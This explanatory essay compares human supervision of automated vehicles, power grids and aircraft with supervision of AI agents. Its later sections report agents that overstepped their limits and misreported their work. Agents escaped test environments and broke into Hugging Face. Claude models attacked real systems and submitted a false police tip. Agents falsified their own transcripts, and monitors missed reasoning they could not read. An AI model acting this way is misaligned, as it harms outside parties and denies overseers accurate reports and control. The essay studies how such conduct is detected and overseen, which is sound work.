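The minimum risk manoeuvre can end on the hard shoulder, beside the road, in the slowest lane or in the car's own lane, whichever seems safest at the time. A car that stops in a live lane is the kind of obstacle that drivers in takeover experiments had to avoid. If the driver behind is travelling at 130 km/h, takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 7 m/s², they need about 147 metres to stop. Fog or a bend could easily hide the stopped car until they were closer than that. The regulation reduces the risk by allowing speeds above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during the manoeuvre, but the car also needs a gap in the traffic and somewhere to go.

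Bainbridge used aircraft as an example of a process that someone or something has to stabilise, because an aircraft cannot stop in the air. The closest it can come to stopping is a steady condition that will remain safe for a while. Before Air France flight 447, most airline crews who lost their speed readings in cruise came to no harm, largely because they changed the nose angle and thrust very little. If the computers on flight 447 had held both steady instead of handing control to the crew at once, the crew might have had minutes to diagnose the fault. The computers would have needed to detect when those settings were no longer safe, for example in a strong updraught.

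Stopping can also be safe for one machine but dangerous for the system it belongs to. A generator that disconnects from a grid protects itself, but the remaining generators and lines have to carry the load without it.

### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, a blackout hit all of mainland Spain and Portugal. An expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, investigated and published its final report in March 2026. The times below come from ENTSO-E's media briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

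| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | The voltage began to rise at many points in Spain |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada tripped, disconnecting 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW began to disconnect in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
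| 12:33:21 | The remaining alternating-current lines to France disconnected |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnected, and the grid collapsed |

The voltage on a grid rises when too little equipment absorbs reactive power, which flows back and forth along the lines without doing useful work. Many of the Spanish generators had been absorbing it, so each time some disconnected, the voltage rose further and caused others to disconnect.

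Grid operators can lower the voltage by connecting shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. The operators had disconnected some of the rest minutes earlier, when the voltage was too low. Staff had to switch the reactors by hand and, according to ENTSO-E, could not reconnect them in time. Even an operator who noticed the voltage rise immediately had only 57 seconds before the first major disconnection and 84 seconds before the collapse. By Bainbridge's rule, a process that leaves people so little time needs an automatic response.

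The official incident scale was also too slow for this fault. According to *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), a blog post that reproduces part of the final report, the scale counts a high voltage as a violation only if it lasts for more than 30 seconds, but the voltage in Spain was more than 10% above its nominal value for 16 seconds.

However, the grid already had fast automation, and some of it made things worse. Automatic protection disconnected the generators, in some cases at lower voltages than the rules allowed or without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Automatic load shedding, which cuts off customers when there is too little generation, worked as intended but could not stop the collapse because it was designed for a different kind of emergency. Cutting off customers also leaves the lines more lightly loaded, which tends to raise the voltage.

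The panel recommended automatic control of shunt reactors, along with checks on generators' protection settings and emergency plans that can handle rapid voltage changes. Its simulations showed that a larger reserve of equipment for absorbing reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but not that automatic switching alone would have been enough. The panel found no single cause. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, responded that it "did not fail".

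Earlier that day, between 12:03 and 12:22, power and voltage on the grid swung back and forth in two episodes of oscillation. Staff in Spain and France damped the oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines. These measures also raised the voltage, although it was still within its permitted range at 12:32. A sensible division of work would leave people to handle problems that develop over several minutes and have automatic controls deal with any sudden side effects.

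### Should the operator be able to override the machine?

Even when the machine responds first, designers must decide whether a person can stop it. The main argument for an override is that the machine may be wrong in a way its designers did not foresee. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, the crew saved the aircraft by switching off the motor that MCAS was using. Bainbridge also thought the public would not accept high-risk systems without a human component.

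The main argument against an override is that people may use it when the machine is responding correctly. The operators at Three Mile Island misunderstood the plant's condition, so the automatic cooling looked like a mistake to them. An operator who has been out of the loop and has only seconds to decide will have difficulty telling a strange but correct response from a faulty one.

If a wrong override does as much harm as a wrong response by the machine, an override is worth having only if

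P(machine is wrong) × P(operator corrects it) > P(machine is right) × P(operator wrongly stops it).

Suppose the machine responds wrongly 1% of the time and operators correct half of those errors. Letting operators override it then does more good than harm only if they stop fewer than about 0.5% of its correct responses. If the machine were wrong only 0.1% of the time, the limit would be about 0.05%. As the machine improves, operators have to be more selective about overriding it, but they also get less practice at judging it.

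Designers can limit an override without removing it. The introduction to Regulation 157 states that the driver can override the system at any time, but later paragraphs qualify this. A light touch on the wheel is not enough, and the force and duration required depend partly on whether the driver is paying attention. The car may weaken or ignore a driver's input that would cause an imminent collision. During an emergency manoeuvre, it may also delay switching off until the danger has passed. These limits seem reasonable if the car has detected the danger correctly, but if it has not, they could stop the driver from correcting its mistake.

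Another way to limit overrides is to delay them until there is some evidence that they are safe. A power plant, for example, could prevent operators from reducing emergency cooling until specified measurements showed that the core had enough water.

### Who is responsible under vehicle law?

Regulation 157 governs vehicle approval. It requires the system to perform the driving task while active, but national law determines who pays compensation or faces prosecution. The regulation also requires a data recorder, which can help establish whether the driver or the system was in control before a crash.

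In June 2026, a UN forum adopted broader rules that also cover vehicles without any driver controls (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, the rules distinguish systems that need a person as a backup from those that do not. If a system that needs a backup gets no response from that person, it must bring the vehicle to a safe state by itself.

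One of the two texts of the new rules, draft Regulation 185, is open to objections for six months from 30 July 2026, according to a United Nations treaty notice (2026), so it cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027. The other is a global technical regulation, which countries have to write into their own law. UN News had expected the new rules to take effect within about a month.

In the UK, the Law Commissions proposed a new legal role in 2022, the "user-in-charge". While the car drives itself, this person sits in it and can operate the controls, but is not legally the driver and does not have to watch the road. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adopted the idea and made the company behind an authorised self-driving system answerable to the regulator for how the car drives. The user is protected from prosecution for the way the car drives itself until they take control or the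 time allowed for a takeover runs out. Under a 2018 Act, the insurer compensates people injured by a car that was driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

The 2024 scheme was still incomplete in July 2026, when Gardner (2026), a lawyer, expected the government to develop further legislation on matters such as authorisation and operator licensing. If a car is not authorised as self-driving, the person at the wheel is still legally the driver, however much of the driving the car does.

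Legal responsibility can therefore pass to people before they understand the situation. A user who takes the wheel after four seconds becomes the driver, although many drivers in simulators had not checked a mirror by then. A court might take this into account. Regulation 157 offers some practical protection during this period, because switching off the lane keeping must not switch off automatic emergency braking.

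## Do these findings hold for people who supervise AI agents?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Its user sets the goal, watches to some extent and steps in when necessary, which makes the user's role a form of supervisory control. Most of the evidence about these users comes from usage data, interviews and incident reports rather than experiments in which researchers introduce a fault. How far the older findings apply therefore depends largely on how similar supervising an agent is to supervising the systems in the older studies.

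People seem to lose track of AI agents for the same reasons they lose track of other automation. However, they often don't face the same extreme shortage of time, because they can usually pause an agent.

### How the job differs

| | Aircraft, car or plant | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the operator has to follow | A fairly fixed set of measurements | Plans, commands, files and web pages that differ with every task |
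| Speed | Seconds to hours, depending on the process | Often several actions a minute, sometimes for many hours |
| Pausing | Impossible in flight, costly in a plant | Usually possible between any two actions |
| Undoing a mistake | Seldom possible | Easy for an edited file with a backup, impossible for a sent message |
| Source of information | Mostly instruments | Largely the agent's own account |

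An analyst can list the facts a pilot needs, but not those needed by someone whose agent repairs software in the morning and books travel in the afternoon. An automatic monitor is also harder to build for an agent, because calculating a residual requires a prediction, and nobody can predict exactly what an agent should do next. The closest equivalent in programming is an automated test, which compares a program's output with the expected output and detects only the mistakes its writer thought to test for.

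The operator's great advantage is being able to pause the agent. If the software holds a risky action until the user approves it, the user can take as long as they want to decide. By Bainbridge's rule, most agent work therefore belongs with the slow processes that can wait for a person. The exceptions are tasks that can't be paused, such as defending a network during an attack, and agents that act without asking, which can delete a database in less time than a driver needs to look up from a phone.

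An agent's account of its work is less reliable than a cockpit instrument. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites studies in which agents misreported what a tool had returned, concealed failures or gave reasons that had not driven their actions. An airspeed indicator can also be wrong, but it shows only a reading, while an agent can support a false report with a plausible explanation.

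In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their main evidence was about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had done and written. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports METR's finding that the agents had researched how to falsify or delete their own transcripts, and had succeeded in altering parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. The changes were small, but METR could not rule out having missed more skilful ones.

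Experts can also take an honest-looking transcript too literally. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests, and said the models appeared to have taken the systems for part of a simulation. The models had written this in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes down as it works. In September, the company withdrew that explanation as too strong. Its researchers had rerun one model, Claude Mythos 5, from points in the transcript, with edits that made it clearer that the target was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but carried on much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic had developed the model and could study the full transcript after the event, so a user who glances at a summary while an agent is running is in a much worse position to question the agent's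 account.

### How often people approve, interrupt and miss

Many agents ask the user's permission before certain actions. Users who face a long series of these requests keep approving them but stop paying close attention to what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues, like several companies, call this approval fatigue.

Anthropic reported in early 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission requests. That figure shows little by itself, although it is often taken as a sign of fatigue. The more important measure is the share of harmful requests that people refuse, which can't be worked out from the approval rate. If one of an agent's 200 daily requests were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of them, and someone who approved everything without looking would approve 100%.

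In a separate February 2026 analysis of Claude Code, Anthropic found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. With experience, users seem to move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This could be sensible, since it saves attention for the moments that need it, but it could also be a move towards the kind of monitoring that people do badly. Experienced users probably also give agents longer and harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions however well they were watching.

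There is less evidence about what people miss. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study by Dhanorkar and others of experienced developers who oversaw coding agents. The developers treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both shortcuts save time and usually work, but when the agent departs from its plan or the tests don't cover a mistake, they fail without the developer seeing anything unusual. The developers also became so distant from the code that they had trouble finding and fixing even simple problems, much like operators who have watched a process without controlling it.

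Reviewing every request carefully is hardly practical, since 200 requests at 15 seconds each would take 50 minutes. Asking the reviewer about fewer requests may catch more harmful actions. As an invented example, suppose a tired reviewer who sees 200 requests a day catches 20% of the harmful ones. A filter then passes on only the ten riskiest requests, which include 80% of the harmful ones. With more time for each request, the reviewer catches 70% of the harmful ones passed on, or 56% of the total. This filter would be an improvement as long as the reviewer caught more than 25% of the harmful requests it passed on.

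Companies could measure how often reviewers miss an agent's errors by planting known errors in its work and counting how many they catch, as Mitchell and colleagues propose. They would need to plant many, because a reviewer who misses 3 of 20 might have a true miss rate anywhere between about 3% and 38%. Planting errors also makes errors more common, and people detect common signals better than rare ones, so the test would probably overstate how many real errors the reviewer catches. But the added errors would also help by giving the reviewer more reason to keep looking.

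### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues go further than saying that oversight is hard. They argue that it "degrades the overseer". Their argument has three steps:

1. A person who uses an agent has to pursue their own goal, follow a large and fast stream of information, and judge each request as an expert would. Current interfaces do little to help.
2. People who delegate work for long periods lose the skill and critical judgement they need to check it. Those who start with agents may never acquire them.
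3. The decline could feed on itself. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. These make users less careful still.

The first step has the best support, from the developers in Dhanorkar's study and from decades of work on other automation.

The second step is plausible, but the evidence comes mostly from other activities. Mitchell and colleagues rely on older automation research, studies of people who use chatbots, and programmers' own descriptions of how dull and tiring it is to supervise an agent. They also cite an experiment in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed less connectivity between brain regions. This is a reasonable sign that the writers were doing less of the work, but it doesn't show that they had lost an ability. Nor were any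 of them overseeing an agent. Even the Polish colonoscopy study could not distinguish lost skill from a habit of waiting for the machine. To establish the second step, researchers would have to test the same overseers over several months and find that they catch fewer errors.

The third step is an extrapolation, and Mitchell and colleagues present it as a potential loop. Each link has some support, since users tend to prefer agreeable and confident answers and developers train models on human feedback. But they do not measure the whole loop in any deployed agent. Developers can also break the loop by measuring success by something other than approval, such as whether the code still works a month later.

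Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent follows a plan with many steps and takes actions that a person has to authorise. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to settle into good habits. The two tools do differ, but the reply doesn't show that people fail to adapt. The rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users suggests that some do adapt.

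Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but point out that explanations can be wrong, can anchor the user's judgement, and need attention that the user is already short of. For example, the Army aviators' comprehension fell when a display explained the automation. No interface can fix a job in which one person approves requests all day. For such jobs, Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, regular work without AI, and reviewers who don't benefit from approving the result.

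The last objection is that well-aligned agents, which reliably do what people want, will need no overseer. The reply is that nobody has demonstrated such reliability, and that training on users' preferences assumes those users judge well. The incidents of 2026 support the first part. In the longer run, the objection may matter more than this reply suggests. An agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes is safer even if its user catches only half as large a share of them, because fewer get through.

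Fewer mistakes can get through with a better agent even if its user catches a smaller share of them. For example, if an agent makes 100 serious mistakes a year and its user catches 60%, 40 get through. If a better agent makes 10 and its user catches 30%, 7 get through. Those 7 could still do more damage overall if they are far more harmful, which is possible when people trust a better agent with more important work.

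### Being informed and being in control

Companies often describe a person who reviews an AI system's work as a "human in the loop". Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that the phrase confuses two kinds of loop. In an information loop, a person is kept informed, as when someone asks a colleague to keep them in the loop about a project. In a control loop, information flows from sensors to a controller and instructions flow back to the machinery, as when an engineer steers a remote robot. Wilson and colleagues think companies use the phrase to suggest that the person has control when they may only be informed, and call this practice "humanwashing" by analogy with greenwashing.

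They mainly address systems that make decisions about people, such as in healthcare or finance, where the result doesn't flow back to the source of the information. Agents fit the idea of a loop better, because an agent acts, observes the result and acts again, and a person can intervene at each turn. But the distinction between information and control is still useful for agents, because a user can have one without the other. Reading a log the next morning gives a user information but no control, and a user with control can still click "approve" on a command they don't understand. Earlier research on operators out of the loop mostly concerned the loss of information, which an approval button doesn't restore.

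Adding a person to an AI system may not improve the result. Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and others of more than 100 experiments, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses came in tasks that involved making decisions, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. The combination did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people, but it did better than the people alone when the AI was not.

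The experiments may show that reviewers overrule good advice about as readily as bad, which is the same problem as an operator switching off a correct emergency response. If so, as agents improve, a reviewer who could once correct them may start to do harm by overruling them. However, the experiments did not test the supervision of long-running agents, and they mostly measured average accuracy. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if they prevent a rare disaster.

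### The false police tip

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, visit randomly selected web pages, make up example tasks for them and carry those tasks out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The model filled in and submitted the form for tips, indicating that it might have information about a case.

Anthropic noticed the false tip about two months after Claude submitted it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about it until the company told them on 7 October, 81 days after the submission. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never sent to investigators.

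The harm stayed small because of how the receiving website handled tips. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of unintended action. In the other three, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Anthropic says all the cases it has found had minimal impact, and it calls most of them "persistence", meaning that the model works around an obstacle instead of stopping.

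Nothing in the system broke, and nothing in the test would have set off a conventional alarm. Filling in a form was the sort of thing the task called for. To see the problem, someone had to know that this form was live, that it went to the police and that the model had no information to give. Because the pages were chosen at random, no one had looked at the site beforehand or formed an expectation of what the model should do there. This was a failure of perception in Endsley's sense, but hardly one of attention, since a person would have had to watch many harmless page visits to catch one bad submission.

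A faster takeover would not have helped either, because a submitted form can't be recalled. Requiring approval for every submission to an outside website would have stopped this one if the reviewer was alert, but it would also have produced a large number of approval requests, because the test consisted largely of such tasks. Running the test on copies of the pages would have removed the danger without relying on anyone's attention.

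### Computer monitors for agents

After its first disclosures, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for other cases of models reaching the internet. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. A person spending one minute on each flagged transcript would need about 77 working years. People can't monitor at this scale, and AI monitors are now the main form of oversight for agents that developers use internally, according to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026).

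Some monitors act immediately. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that looks for attempts to escape a test environment or unexpected internet access, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This resembles the automatic shutdown of a reactor, but the case for it is stronger because a stopped agent has no equivalent of the decay heat that must still be removed from a reactor after shutdown. An unnecessary stop usually means losing only some work.

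Other supervisors read transcripts afterwards. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the three incidents it had studied most closely, the new blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably. The filter that blocks dangerous actions in Claude Code would have stopped two of the three incidents. A newer set of monitors that read the models' written reasoning missed the worst incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, because they treated the model's claim that everything was a simulation as true. Anthropic's investigators had made the same mistake at first.

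Three incidents are too few to show how reliable any of these monitors is, since a monitor that caught all three could still miss up to 63% of similar incidents. Anthropic also ran the test after it knew what had happened, so the results are weak evidence of how the monitors would handle an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour. An AI monitor may overlook a hazard that its instructions don't mention, as Shin's chest-scan experiment suggests. If the developer builds the monitor from the same model as the agent, both may also overlook the same problems.

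A monitor also has to be running. OpenAI said that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face, but the system was not running at the time. Neither were the alarms that FirstEnergy's operators relied on in 2003. Anthropic's first search had a similar gap. It covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed a set from runs that also had internet access, including an incident from January that the company found only in August. monika_j and Hobbhahn therefore want independent evaluators inside AI companies to check that monitors cover every internal use, can detect serious misbehaviour and deserve trust.

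More than a day's warning is far more than pilots usually get. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so a working alarm could have left people plenty of time to stop them. Understanding what agents have done takes longer, and the outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI working it out. It makes sense to stop an agent first and diagnose the problem afterwards, which pilots cannot do in flight.

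Monitors that read a model's written reasoning may also become less useful. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is developing monitors that read a model's internal activity directly. This is a little like adding a sensor to the relief valve at Three Mile Island instead of relying on an indicator that showed only whether the valve had been signalled to close. Anthropic already uses such tools in some of its monitors, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

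The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute says the limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood. For now, a designer would be unwise to rely on either a monitor or a person alone. Isolating the agent from systems it doesn't need helps even when both miss something. Anthropic believes its own incidents would not have happened if its test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

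### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
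- intervene or stop the system safely

The Act classifies a system as high-risk by its use, for example in hiring, credit decisions or critical infrastructure. Article 14 could therefore cover an agent that ranks job applicants, but usually wouldn't cover one that writes ordinary software. The Act as passed in 2024 applied these duties from August 2026 to most high-risk systems, and from August 2027 to those built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

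The list covers both information and control, so it requires more than an approval button. Its weak point is that it assumes people who can do these things will do them. The students Skitka tested often followed wrong advice even though they could have checked it. Mitchell and colleagues similarly criticize such rules in general for specifying what overseers must be able to do but rarely addressing whether anyone can do it at every decision.

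Other European rules may encourage companies to appoint a token overseer. Wilson and colleagues point out that some protections in the EU's data protection law apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing". A company might therefore avoid having to provide those protections by adding a person who approves nearly everything, without improving its decisions. A regulator could check for this by asking how often reviewers change a decision, how long they spend on each one and how many planted errors they catch.
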